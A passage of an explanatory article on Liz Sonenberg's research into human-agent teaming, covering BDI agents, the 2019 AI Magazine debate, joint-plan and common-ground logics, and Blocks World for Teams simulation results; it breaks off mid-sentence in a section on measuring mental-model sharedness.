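# Liz Sonenberg on human-agent teaming, shared mental models and joint activity

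## Sonenberg's case for designing agents as team members

Liz Sonenberg is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne who has worked since the early 1990s on teams of computer programs, both with and without human members. She took her doctorate at Monash University and is now Professor Emerita in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Liz Sonenberg*. An online bibliography, *Liz Sonenberg*, lists at least 126 papers between 1978 and 2025, most of them written with colleagues. The earliest are on mathematical logic. She then published on databases in the 1980s, followed by simulations of emergencies in anaesthesia, a 1992 paper on how agents plan as a team, many papers on negotiation and, since about 2017, studies of AI systems that explain their decisions. STEM Women's directory entry, *Liz Sonenberg*, lists her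 research focus as the foundations of teamwork in AI, especially decision support in "hybrid teams comprised of humans and software agents".

### Agents, teams and shared mental models

A *software agent* is a program that perceives its surroundings, holds goals and chooses its own actions. Suppose Ana is cooking dinner for eight guests with the help of a program that runs her oven. The program is an agent because it reads a thermometer in the meat, has the goal of finishing the roast at eight o'clock, and decides when to raise or lower the heat. A kitchen timer is not an agent, since it just rings when Ana has set it to ring.

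Sonenberg and many others in her field study *BDI agents*, which are built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the oven program, the beliefs are data about the world, such as that the meat is at 40 degrees and the guests arrive at eight. The desire is the finished roast. The intention is the plan the program has selected, such as holding the oven at 160 degrees until half past seven. This plan works as a commitment, which the program drops only if new data show that the plan has succeeded or cannot succeed. The terms come from the philosophy of action, but here they name parts of a program and don't imply that it has an inner life.

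Ana and the program form a *human-agent team* because they depend on one another to reach a common goal. Their cooking is a *joint activity* because they do it together by coordinating their actions, unlike two strangers making separate suppers in a hostel kitchen. *Interdependence* means any way in which one member's work depends on the other's. Ana's potatoes need the same oven as the roast, and her gravy needs the roast's juices. A warning that the meat is cooking too fast would also help her, though she could manage without one.

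A *shared mental model* is the overlap in what team members know and expect about the task and about each other. Ana expects the roast to come out at half past seven and knows that the program cannot smell burning. The program has a record that she will want the oven at that time for the potatoes. A guest then phones to say that the train is late and everyone will arrive at nine, so Ana changes her plan. The program has no access to the call and no model of what Ana knows, so it still finishes the roast for eight. The meat is dry even though Ana and the program each did their own job well.

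### Why teamwork has to go in at the start

Sonenberg's case for designing agents as team members concerns systems that fail even though each part works. In *Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau and colleagues, 2017), she and her co-authors warn that handing tasks to autonomous agents may increase people's workload if the agents do not share the right information, because people then spend their time working out why the agents behave as they do.

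A "delay" button would help Ana only with the one change its designer foresaw. To handle late guests in general, the program needs to represent what else depends on the roast, register that the plan has changed, and use a cooking method it can interrupt. These are properties of the program's reasoning, so no one can add them to the control panel afterwards.

Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Alonso Vera of NASA's Ames Research Center gave a detailed version of the argument in *No AI Is an Island* (2019), an article in *AI Magazine*. They define "teaming intelligence" as "knowledge, skills, and strategies with respect to managing interdependence". Their central claim is that machines need more collaborative skill as they become more capable. They argue that machines do not get simpler to use as they get smarter, and point out that pilots typically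 need longer training for advanced airliners than for earlier ones.

They criticize the habit of treating humans as the weak component and trying to design them out of the system. People usually remain in it anyway, setting its goals, watching for anomalies and taking over when the automation fails. Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five.

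What should designers do instead? Johnson and Vera want them to start from the interdependencies in the work and let these dictate the automation. Some are required, such as the use of a shared resource, and some are opportunistic, such as a timely warning. Three properties then let the members manage them:

- *Observability*: each member can see the relevant state of the other. Ana can read the temperature of the meat, and the program can register that she has left the kitchen.
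- *Predictability*: each can anticipate the other's next actions well enough to plan around them.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does, by a command or by something milder, such as a suggestion.

All of this has to happen early because, in their words, "design-time choices will limit runtime options".

Their best evidence is a planning system that NASA Ames fielded in 2002 for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers entered the day's activities and the constraints on them, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a "Plan All" button. The software returned a schedule that fitted in as much science as the rovers' resources allowed. The schedule looked scrambled to the engineers, who could hardly check it or change it. They nicknamed the system "the blender", and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed. The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place.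 Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and concluded that they wanted pins only to stop the software from moving everything around. The AI team then wrote a new algorithm that disturbed the engineers' own placements as little as possible while still optimising the plan. The engineers could now produce plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA used the system for later Mars missions and for crew schedules on the International Space Station. This fits the argument, because the engineers had asked for a change to the interface but the repair that worked was a change to the optimiser.

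The US Navy's littoral combat ship is a weaker example. Automation cut its crew to about 55, a third of a frigate's. Those sailors needed 18 months of training, compared with six for other crews, and their average age was 30, compared with 21 on other navy ships. Johnson and Vera report that the ship could achieve about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so each sailor achieved no more than on a frigate, despite being more senior. But Johnson and Vera concede that they have no data on how much effort the designers put into teaming. The ship is a good example of disappointing automation, but we can only guess whether better teamwork design would have rescued it.

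Another of their examples is now out of date. They contrasted Tesla's driver-assistance system, which had been on sale for years, with Google's Waymo cars, which gave the driver no role and had not reached the market. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Full automation can succeed in some settings, and the case for teamwork is stronger where people still have to set the goals and deal with what the designers did not foresee.

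### The 2019 exchange in *AI Magazine*

Sonenberg replied to the article in a letter, *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), written with Philip Cohen of Monash University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Candace Sidner of Worcester Polytechnic Institute. All four had worked on the subject for a long time. They welcomed the article but objected to its framing, writing that the case was "not new nor as neglected as this article suggests". They said that they and many others had been making it for three decades, and that a rich literature already offered theories of teamwork, computational models of it and empirical work showing that the models were useful.

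The letter is short and describes no experiments. It is mostly a reading list of thirteen publications from 1988 to 2012, including "Planned Team Activity", the paper on joint plans that Sonenberg wrote with five colleagues. Nine of the thirteen have at least one of the four signatories as an author, so the list is partly a defence of their own work. But the complaint has substance, because Johnson and Vera's article cites none of the thirteen. Many of its thirty references come from research on human factors (how people work with machines) and on organisations.

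Johnson and Vera replied beneath the letter that they were "most certainly not claiming that research on team intelligence is new". They had looked at systems in use, rather than attempting a survey, and found that many worked poorly with people. They wrote for those who "still do not get it", which they said included much of the AI community and of general engineering. They accepted that they were restating a long-standing position and proposed a united front.

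The reply was a partial concession. The article had opened by saying that teaming intelligence had not yet received significant attention from the AI community, whereas the reply placed the neglect mainly in design and engineering. The two sides agreed that teamwork was valuable but disagreed about whether the case for it was new and who had neglected it. Both can be right, since a research literature can grow for thirty years while the people who build products ignore it.

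Neither side asked why that had happened, and the question is awkward for Sonenberg and her co-signatories. If sound theories were available from 1988 on, engineers either did not know about them or knew about them and found them hard to use. A reading list helps only if the engineers did not know about the theories.

### The 2024 keynote

Five years later, Sonenberg gave a keynote in Auckland at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems that she had helped to run since its early years. In her one-page entry in the proceedings, *Agents and Humans* (Sonenberg, 2024), she says she will reflect on two decades of research topics in the AAMAS community, on "human-agent collectives" and on "selected challenges for human-centred AI".

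Five of her eight references concern how automation affects the people who work with it. The oldest, Lisanne Bainbridge's classic "Ironies of Automation" (1983), describes how automation leaves human operators with the hardest tasks while depriving them of practice. Sonenberg's biography on the same page describes her research focus as human-centred AI, "especially mechanisms to support human decision making", and does not contain the word "teamwork". Her recent papers fit that description. Several deal with explanations of AI decisions, and one with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. She now describes her field with more emphasis on the human decision-maker, but a one-page abstract is too little to establish whether she would now argue for teamwork differently.

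### Tool or teammate

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and the most prominent critic of the teammate idea, also calls his approach "human-centred AI". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined them as tools that extend a person's abilities.

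Shneiderman's first objection, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, is that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants, and he expects that to remain so. He approves of the US Air Force's switch from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles because the newer term makes clear that a person is responsible for what the aircraft does.

He also thinks that the metaphor leads to poor designs. One team had its rescue robot send operators text descriptions of what its camera picked up, when the video would have given them more detail in less time. The word also raises expectations that the machine can't meet. On this point he can quote Clifford Nass, whose studies had shown that people respond socially to computers, but who later concluded with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". Shneiderman would rather have designers build "supertools"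 and "tele-bots", which are highly automated devices under a person's control. In Ana's kitchen that might mean a large, clear display of the roast's progress and a dial, instead of a program that negotiates with her about the cooking.

The best reply to Shneiderman comes from *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee grants that his arguments have merit, but it distinguishes team membership from equality, which he conflates. Team members need interdependent roles, but not equal abilities, authority or responsibility. A search dog belongs to a disaster-response team, though it is neither in command nor liable for mistakes. A soldier's map and helmet also improve performance, but they are tools because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. The committee adds that the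 need for coordination grows as the technology becomes more capable.

This answers most of the argument from responsibility. The two camps disagree less about design than their slogans suggest, since the committee of the National Academies also wants machines to do what machines do best and calls human-like features misleading. The argument from expectations holds up better. It is a claim about how people react to a word, which only experiments can settle, and the committee's defence relies largely on its own judgement. The committee concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, and it lists as an open question whether models of human teams suit human-AI teams at all. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI, still found that use of the word "teammate" had outpaced the evidence for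 it.

The two sides disagree much less when they consider the same machine. Shneiderman cites the Mars rovers as advanced automation under human control and denies that they are teammates, while Johnson and Vera cite the rovers' planning software as a triumph of teaming. Yet both sides ought to be pleased with the repaired planner, which respected the engineers' own arrangement of the day. The harder cases involve software that acts on its own initiative while nobody is at the controls. Its designer has to decide what it should know about the people it works with, and calling it a "tool" does little to help with that decision.

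Sonenberg does not appear to have answered Shneiderman herself, so the committee's reply should not be taken as hers. The 2019 letter came before his book, and the references for her 2024 keynote do not include him. She signed a warning with Miller and colleagues that autonomy without shared information can add to people's work, and Shneiderman could agree with it.

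## Theories of joint plans, roles and common ground

Ana's oven program dried out the roast because nothing in it represented her change of plan. To prevent this, a designer has to know what team members must share before their separate actions become joint activity. Sonenberg and changing groups of colleagues worked on that question between 1992 and 2017. They produced definitions, algorithms and proofs, which show what follows from particular assumptions about teams but cannot show how well a real team would perform.

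### Joint plans and the teams that carry them out

Kinny, Sonenberg, Ljungberg, Tidhar, Rao and Werner presented "Planned Team Activity" at a workshop in 1992 and published it in 1994. Their agents work in environments that change too quickly for them to compute every plan from scratch, so designers supply a library of ready-made plans. To work in teams, these agents also need joint plans, in which different members carry out different steps.

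Grosz and Kraus (1996) describe the model in some detail in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* and compare it with their own. (Barbara Grosz later signed the 2019 letter with Sonenberg.) A team's library consists of the plans that all its members have. Its *skills* are the basic actions it can perform, including any that no member can perform alone. A joint plan becomes a *role plan* when particular agents or subteams take on its steps.

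Suppose a warehouse has a 70-kilogram crate and three robots called red, blue and green. Red and blue each have an arm that can lift 40 kilograms, and green has no arm. The joint plan is to open the door, lift the crate at both ends, carry it to the lorry and put it down.

1. *Checking skills.* Before the day's work starts, the software can compute which groups could carry out the plan. Neither red nor blue can lift the crate alone, but the pair can. No pair that includes green can do it.
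2. *Forming the team.* An order arrives to load the crate. A central controller consults the results and picks red and blue.
3. *Assigning roles.* The general plan mentions only positions, such as front carrier and rear carrier. The controller puts red at the front and blue at the rear.
4. *Synchronising.* The role plan includes a message after every step. Red opens the door and broadcasts that it has succeeded, and blue waits for this message before lifting. If red's grip slips, red broadcasts the failure. The team can then go back and try a different step or a different assignment of roles, if the library offers one.

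The procedure is definite enough to program, but parts of it are rigid. Skills never change in this model, so red and blue stay on the list even when red's battery is too low to lift anything. If only blue has a plan for using a trolley, the team cannot use that plan, because red's library does not contain it. If both robots need the same narrow aisle, the plan works only if its author foresaw the problem.

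Nguyen and Wobcke later loosened the procedure. In *A Flexible Framework for SharedPlans*, they built a general platform whose team-forming processes resemble those of Kinny, Sonenberg and colleagues. Its leader also starts from a fixed list of capabilities, but then asks every candidate to confirm. If one refuses or fails to answer in time, the leader cancels the team. Otherwise it asks the members to propose plans and bid for roles. Each member confirms its role only if it finds the whole assignment feasible, so Red could turn down the job because of its battery.

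### Joint intentions and SharedPlans

Members of a team often find things out at different times. Suppose two team members, red and blue, are lifting a crate to load it onto a lorry, and blue detects that the lorry has left. If loading the crate were only blue's own goal, blue would drop the goal at once and lower its end while red went on lifting.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argued that simultaneous, coordinated actions are not enough for joint action, because a team must also be aware of how the whole effort is going and care about it. They defined joint commitments and *joint intentions* to capture the difference. Hepple, Dennis and Fisher explain in *A Common Basis for Agent Organisations in BDI Languages* that members must keep the team's goal until they all agree that they have achieved it, that it is impossible or that it no longer matters. A member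 who privately discovers that the goal is impossible takes on a new commitment to tell the others, and must do so before abandoning the job.

Grosz and Kraus's theory, *SharedPlans*, contains no such rule. It builds joint activity out of the intentions and beliefs of individuals. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna and they will make the dessert together. They have a SharedPlan under these conditions:

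- They agree on a recipe for the dinner, and each knows that the other agrees. The recipe may still have gaps.
- Each intends that they make the dinner and that the other person succeed with his or her part.
- Kate has a plan for the appetizer, Dan has one for the lasagna, and they have a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert.

In the theory, cooperation comes mainly from each person's intention that the other succeed. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, but she can only intend *that* Dan's lasagna turn out well, because he is making it. An agent with such an intention must consider any action that it believes would help. If Kate notices that they will both need the same pan at seven o'clock, she will therefore consider telling Dan.

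But if Kate decides to drop out of the dinner altogether, whether she tells him depends on her other intentions, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus consider this an advantage over joint intentions, because a designer can build agents that would tell a partner or agents that might not. For two robots holding a heavy crate, though, the rigid rule seems better.

Grosz and Kraus thought their SharedPlans account more general than "Planned Team Activity", mainly because it covers partial plans. Kate and Dan, for example, can start cooking before they have chosen a dessert or decided who will whip the cream, whereas the teams in Sonenberg and her colleagues' paper need a complete plan from the library. Under SharedPlans, a group can also combine what different members know into a new recipe and hire outsiders for some of the work. Its definition of ability takes account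 of the time and the circumstances, so a robot with a flat battery no longer counts as able to lift.

Grosz and Kraus also disputed the claim that Sonenberg and her colleagues had met the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for "shared cooperative activity". Bratman requires participants to respond to one another, commit to the joint activity and support one another in it. Grosz and Kraus accepted that teams which can switch to another step or role are responsive, but they found no treatment of mutual support or helpful behaviour.

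These criticisms are fair, but they come from Grosz and Kraus, whose rival theory, SharedPlans, is more general but leaves some practical problems unsolved. They acknowledge that "Planned Team Activity" contains a detailed algorithm for forming teams and a way to synchronise them, neither of which their own theory provides. They also leave open how agents should fill the gaps in a partial plan or settle conflicts between intentions. Nguyen and Wobcke add that SharedPlans does not explain how agents can reach mutual belief in practice. They are just as critical of the practical systems, including the one by Kinny, Sonenberg and colleagues, which they consider poorly grounded in theory and therefore hard to understand. "Planned Team Activity" is much closer to a working program than SharedPlans, though SharedPlans better describes what collaborators need.

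### What an agent owes its team

A role plan specifies who does what, but not what an agent should do when its part in the plan conflicts with another of its goals.

In *On social commitment, roles and preferred goals*, Cavedon and Sonenberg (1998) modelled what influences how an agent ranks its goals, with emphasis on the obligations that come with its role in a relationship. A role also limits how far one agent can influence another. As front carrier, red might have an obligation to blue to match blue's speed, but blue's requests would not affect when red recharges.

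The two then worked with Frank Dignum and David Morley on putting such duties into the reasoning of a BDI agent. *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* distinguishes norms from obligations. Suppose everyone in an office arrives at nine. This is a *norm* if people regard it as good for the group, perhaps because it makes meetings easier to plan. Nobody punishes latecomers directly, but someone who always arrives at ten will slowly lose standing. It is an *obligation* if the organisation has a rule with a penalty, such as losing an hour's pay for being late more than three times. For a program, a penalty is just a low ranking that its designer gives to certain outcomes.

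They define obligations and norms by ranking possible states of the world. An agent has an obligation to bring about *p* when *q* is true if states with both *p* and *q* rank above states with *q* but not *p*, and *p* is true in all the best states in which *q* is true. For obligations the ranking reflects penalties, and for norms it reflects the benefit to the group. Each obligation also specifies who owes it, to whom, and which organisation enforces it. An agent's obligations to one person within one organisation must be consistent, but its obligations to different people may clash.

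A standard BDI agent repeatedly selects an event, lists the plans that could respond to it, chooses among them and acts. In the modified version, a duty enters the queue of events as soon as its condition becomes true. The agent can then weigh the duty against its other options instead of following it automatically.

Their example is Al, a program that gathers information for Bob, its boss, and Chris, a co-worker. Al owes each of them a service at the same time and cannot provide both. A norm also requires Al to tell either person if it does not intend to do their task. Al therefore has eight options, such as doing Bob's task and telling Chris, or doing neither task and telling nobody. Obligations to a boss rank above obligations to a co-worker, so Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. If Chris is under severe personal stress, and the organisation has a norm against overburdening such people,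 Al may choose either task.

The duty to tell affects the agent's decision even before the duty applies. Suppose Bob's task is trivial, but leaving him uninformed would be serious and Al has no way to reach him. If Al considered the duty to tell only after deciding to skip the task, it would be too late. The modified loop therefore works out which duties each option would create before the agent chooses.

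To handle conflicts between an agent's own goals and its duties, Dignum and colleagues propose treating the goals as a further ranking, based on the agent's own interests, and letting the designer decide which ranking comes first. An agent that puts its own goals above its norms and obligations is "selfish", and one that puts obligations above norms is "legalistic". The theory can therefore represent both loyal and disloyal team members, but it does not show which a designer should build. Dignum and colleagues say that they have no complete method for finding and resolving conflicts. They report no experiments, and they assume that the norms and obligations stay the same throughout.

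On this account, a team member is obliged to do its part in the plan and to warn the team if it won't. The warning is compulsory under joint intentions theory, while in SharedPlans it depends on what else the agent intends. Dignum and colleagues treat the warning as a norm, which the agent can break but is penalised for breaking. They also explain that obligations make joint plans more stable because a member that no longer values the team's goal still faces a penalty for leaving, even though it loses nothing if the plan fails.

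### Four definitions of common ground

All these theories assume that team members share some information and know that they share it. The idea of *common ground* comes mainly from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who defines it in *Common Ground* (2025) as everything that a set of people believe they share, including their knowledge, perceptions and assumptions. Two tennis players, for example, must assume that they both know the rules.

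Tim Miller, Jens Pfau, Sonenberg and the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima wanted a definition precise enough for building agents. They found that earlier definitions differed, and wrote a formal logic for each of four of them. Their running example is a drone and its human operator on a search-and-rescue mission. In the formulas below, *p* stands for any statement, such as "the lake is dry".

*Common belief* is the simplest version. Everyone in the group believes *p*, everyone believes that everyone believes *p*, and so on without end. If EB(*p*) means that everyone believes *p*, and EBᵏ(*p*) repeats this *k* times, the definition is:

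CB(*p*) holds if and only if EBᵏ(*p*) holds for every *k* ≥ 1.

This is too strict for many teams, because the operator may doubt that the lake is dry and still go along with it for the sake of the search. The second definition therefore uses *acceptance*, which means treating a statement as true whether or not one believes it. If EA(*p*) means that everyone accepts *p*, then *collective acceptance* is the common belief that everyone accepts it:

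CA(*p*) ↔ CB(EA(*p*)).

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Raimo Tuomela had given longer definitions, which also require that everyone actually accepts *p*. Miller and colleagues proved that this extra condition is unnecessary. In their logic, agents are never wrong about what they themselves accept, so a common belief that everyone accepts *p* already implies that everyone does.

Both definitions have an odd consequence, which is that whatever is common ground in a group is also common ground in every part of it. If all Australians share the view that English is the language to use, then so do two immigrants with the same mother tongue talking to each other. The authors find this implausible. Their third definition, *context-dependent common ground*, attaches each acceptance to a context *c*, which may be an activity or a group:

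CAᶜ(*p*) ↔ CBᶜ(EAᶜ(*p*)).

A family can now accept that its yearly holiday spot is great while the two children accept between themselves that it is not. Similarly, the drone can report that a region is empty but plan as though it were not empty when the operator orders a search there.

Real activities draw on several contexts at once. The drone and its operator share the rules of their organisation, what they have learned on earlier missions and what they establish during this one. The fourth definition, *salient common ground*, is the authors' own, and it combines these sources for an activity *a*:

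CGᵃ(*p*) ↔ CBᵃ(ESAᵃ(*p*)).

Here ESAᵃ(*p*) means that everyone accepts *p* after combining the contexts that matter for the activity. The combination starts with what the members have accepted during the activity itself, then adds the other contexts in order of priority, skipping any that is inconsistent with what is already included.

Suppose the lake was dry on every earlier mission, and the organisation's rules require a search of any dry area. The two contexts imply that the team should search the lake only when combined. During the mission the drone detects water and informs the operator, and both now accept that the lake is not dry. This overrides what they knew from earlier missions, so they no longer have a reason to search the lake. Drawing such conclusions from two sources improves on an earlier proposal by Pfau and colleagues, which did not allow it.

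However, the rule for conflicts is crude because it skips a whole context even if only one statement in it causes the conflict. In the lake example, the drone would lose everything else it shares with the operator from earlier missions, such as the operator's preferences, because one old belief about the lake was wrong. The paper's worked example loses a harmless statement this way, though the paper does not discuss this as a problem. A practical system would need to remove only the outdated statement.

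### What the proofs show

Miller and colleagues proved that all four logics are sound and complete, meaning that each logic's rules of proof yield exactly the statements that are true in every situation it allows. Grosz and Kraus had pointed out in 1996 that neither their own theory nor "Planned Team Activity" dealt with soundness and completeness. The proofs show that the definitions are coherent, but not whether they describe real teams.

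Two other results are more useful to a designer. In all four logics, if everyone in the group believes that *p* is common ground, then it is. But when *p* is not common ground, the members need not realise this. Ana's program could still record dinner at eight as common ground long after Ana had changed her mind. That record is only one member's presupposition, so a well-designed program should look for signs that the other members no longer share it.

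Miller and colleagues deliberately allowed for this kind of error. In a rival logic by Lorini and colleagues, an agent that believes its group accepts something can never be mistaken. That suits an institution whose members have publicly agreed on something, but Miller and colleagues consider it far too strong for common ground, since people often misunderstand each other in conversation and often share assumptions with strangers they have never consulted.

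### Can agents hold endlessly nested beliefs?

All four definitions rest on common belief, which involves an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Allan objected in 2013 that such definitions demand infinite processing. Miller and colleagues accept the criticism as valid but reply that an agent need not work through the series. If several people in a room see a vase fall, each can note that its fall is common belief. An agent can likewise store that one sentence and use it to answer questions about beliefs nested to any depth.

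They also consider stopping after three levels. This would make the definition finite, but a group could then have common ground without all its members believing they had it.

The reply deals with storage but doesn't settle when an agent is justified in storing the sentence. The drone and its operator are in different places, and their radio may fail. Suppose the drone reports that the lake is wet. It cannot be sure that the report has arrived until the operator confirms it, and the operator cannot be sure that the confirmation has arrived until the drone answers. Each message settles one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but leaves the next level open. Nguyen and Wobcke avoid this problem in their platform by assuming that agents are truthful and that every message arrives correctly within a known time. Where that assumption fails, the stored sentence is a guess, though often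 a reasonable one.

The logics involve other idealisations too. Their agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which neither people nor robots can do. The agents also all know which groups matter for the activity and in what order. The logics describe common ground at a given moment but not how people build and repair it. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that people in conversation rely on their own knowledge rather than mutual knowledge more often than one would expect. A program that treated its operator as an ideal reasoner would therefore make poor predictions.

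Sonenberg has kept up her early interest in logic, and her survey *Logics and collaboration* appeared in the *Logic Journal of the IGPL* in 2023. In the 2017 paper, she and her co-authors make a modest case for logic, arguing that the idealisations do no harm if one uses the logics to draw distinctions or as a starting point for more concrete models. Their evidence includes their own work on the paper, during which the four of them thought they agreed on what common ground was until writing out the formulas showed them that they did not.

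## Simulation experiments with teams of software agents

Even with a definition of common ground, a designer must still decide which facts the agents should send one another. Sending everything is the easiest policy to program, but agents that all react to the same information may get in each other's way. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016) compared policies by simulation in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*. They let teams of software agents exchange world knowledge, intentions or both, and measured how long each team took to finish a job.

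### Blocks World for Teams

The experiment used *Blocks World for Teams* (BW4T), a simulator that Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote *No AI Is an Island*, had created with other colleagues. A team has to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and carry them to a drop zone in a given order, such as yellow, red, yellow. The agents have a map, but they must enter a room to detect its blocks. They cannot see one another, so they depend on messages to learn what their teammates are doing. Each map in this experiment had nine rooms and 35 blocks, of which the team needed six.

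Singh and colleagues took four forms of interdependence from research on human work groups. In order of increasing dependence, they are:

- *Pooled*: the members can succeed without interacting. Singh and colleagues left this form out as too simple.
- *Sequential*: one member's part follows another's, as in a relay race. In the simulation, one agent delivers the first three blocks and another delivers the last three, though it may start searching earlier.
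- *Reciprocal*: the members take turns, as surgical teams often do. The colours alternate and each agent can lift only its own set of colours, so each repeatedly has to wait for the other.
- *Team*: the members work at the same time and may perform a single action together. Some blocks are "heavy", which means that a second agent must help to lift them before the first can carry them away.

The team task also differs from the others in ways unrelated to lifting, since its agents can take blocks of any colour and deliver them in any order. If a kind of message helps more in this task, the heavy blocks may therefore not be the reason.

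The agents had six kinds of message:

| Intentions | World knowledge |
|---|---|
| The sender is going to a certain room | A block of a required colour is in a certain room |
| The sender intends to collect a certain block | The sender has picked up a certain block |
| The sender has delivered a certain block | The sender has searched a certain room |

A delivery counts as an intention here because it implies the sender has dropped its old goal and may have a new one. Agents that received intentions avoided rooms and blocks a teammate had already chosen, while those that received world knowledge skipped rooms others had searched and stopped looking for colours others had found.

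Singh and colleagues combined two maps, two team sizes and three forms of interdependence into 12 setups, and tested each with agents sharing world knowledge, intentions or both. They then added heavy blocks to the sequential and reciprocal tasks, which gave four more setups, and tested each of these with three rules about who should receive which messages. They ran each of the resulting 48 conditions 30 times, for a total of 1,440 runs. Every team communicated, so the experiment compares kinds of message but does not measure how much communication helps compared with none.

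### Which messages helped

The four-agent teams consisted of two pairs, with each pair responsible for one share of the work.

| Task | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | World knowledge helped significantly more | No significant difference |
| Reciprocal | World knowledge helped more, by a smaller margin | Intentions gave the best times |
| Team | Intentions helped more | Intentions helped more |

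For team tasks, the advantage of intentions was significant in all but two combinations.

Suppose one agent delivers yellow blocks and another delivers red ones. A message that there is a red block in room 6 saves the red carrier time. Learning that its partner is fetching a yellow block helps it little, since it could not have taken that block. If there are two red carriers, both may set off for room 6, and one will make the trip for nothing unless it receives a message about the other's intention.

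Singh and colleagues conclude that intentions matter more as interdependence increases. Their claim that intentions contributed more in every form of task in four-agent teams overstates the result for sequential tasks. The whole table fits a simpler reading, in which intentions are useful when two agents might choose the same job. This can happen in every team task, because any agent can take any colour, and in every four-agent team, because the members of a pair share their work. Such overlap is much less of a problem when two agents have separate jobs, even if those jobs depend closely on each other.

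The extra runs with heavy blocks support the same conclusion. Teams finished faster when agents sent their intentions only to their own pair and world knowledge to everyone than when they did the reverse (p = 0.009). An agent's plan to fetch a red block matters mainly to the other red carrier, whereas any agent may come across a block that another needs. In *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk had already argued that designers should specify whom to share information with, as well as what and how much to share. They suggested that sub-teams whose tasks hardly depend on one another need to share little.

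### The conflict with earlier experiments

Earlier BW4T studies had reached different conclusions about whether intentions or world knowledge were more useful in sequential tasks. According to Singh and colleagues, Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker (2012), in *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance*, found intentions more useful. Li and colleagues, who introduced the heavy blocks, found the same for tasks with joint actions. But Wei, Hindriks and Jonker, in *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams*, found that beliefs helped more. In one set-up, five simulated robots had to collect ten blocks in order from twelve rooms. They took about 27 seconds without communication, 22 when they exchanged only goals and 15 when they exchanged only beliefs.

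Singh and colleagues suggest that team composition may explain the conflict. The 2012 teams resembled their own four-agent teams, in which partners could choose the same block, while the result for beliefs matched that of their two-agent teams.

This explains only part of the conflict, because Wei and colleagues used teams of five and ten robots in which any robot could take any block. Intentions should have been especially useful in such teams, and they did help prevent collisions. With ten robots in twelve rooms, exchanging goals removed about 92% of the collisions at doors, compared with 62% for beliefs. But the robots lost time because their goal messages gave a block's number and not its colour. A robot that had not seen the block could not work out which colour its teammate was fetching, so, as Wei and colleagues point out, the robots could not avoid duplicating work.

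Singh and colleagues' agents did include the colour when they announced which block they would collect. The belief messages in the other study also included more about the sender's activity, such as its room and the block it was holding. So the two experiments used similar labels for different messages. That difference may matter as much as team composition, and testing it would require running the same teams with both sets of messages.

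### When more messages slowed the team

Agents generally had more to report about the world than about their intentions. In about two-thirds of the combinations, they sent significantly fewer messages about their intentions than about the world. Singh and colleagues found no correlation between the number of messages and a team's speed, and some of the larger teams did worse with more communication.

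They trace the delay to how their agents chose blocks. Once an agent had located the first block and intended to collect it, the others turned to the second. If several knew where the second block was, they all went there, although only one could pick it up. With better information, more agents therefore made wasted trips. Agents that exchanged only intentions had to search for themselves, which spread them out.

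In a related result, Wei and colleagues found that their robots were no faster with both beliefs and goals than with beliefs alone, because they sometimes avoided collisions by going to more distant rooms. In both studies the extra information was accurate and the agents could process all of it. They lost time because they used a crude rule for acting on it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a different rule could do better.

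Another rule may have made sharing intentions look less useful. An agent went to help with a heavy block only after a teammate had reached the block and asked for help. A cleverer agent could have set off as soon as it was told that a teammate was going to collect that block. The results therefore hold for agents with these rules, and no people took part.

A small student project at Delft University of Technology made a similar comparison with people. In *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*, Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues paired each of 24 participants with a software agent in a task modelled on BW4T. The pairs finished in an average of 1,904 time steps in silence, 1,372 when communicating world knowledge, 1,185 when communicating intentions and 1,165 when communicating both. All three kinds of communication were faster than silence. The difference between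 intentions and world knowledge was not significant, but with six people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

### Measuring sharedness

Singh and colleagues also measured *sharedness*, or how far the agents' mental models agreed. The basic definition comes from a paper by Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Bas Vermeulen in a workshop volume edited by De Vos and Pitt (2010), *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. They treat a mental model as something to which one can put questions. If M₁ and M₂ are the models of two agents and Q is a set of questions, then:

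agreement(M₁, M₂, Q) = number of questions in Q with equivalent answers from both models ÷ number of questions in Q.

A question adds to the agreement only if it can be answered from both models. In their example, Q has 36 questions about the blocks in twelve rooms and nine about the colours the team must deliver. Both agents can answer the nine about the task. One agent has just entered a room and can also answer the three questions about the blocks there, but the other cannot, so the agreement is 9/45. When the first agent reports what it has found, the agreement rises to 12/45.

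Some questions matter more than others. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, therefore divide a model into components and take a weighted sum:

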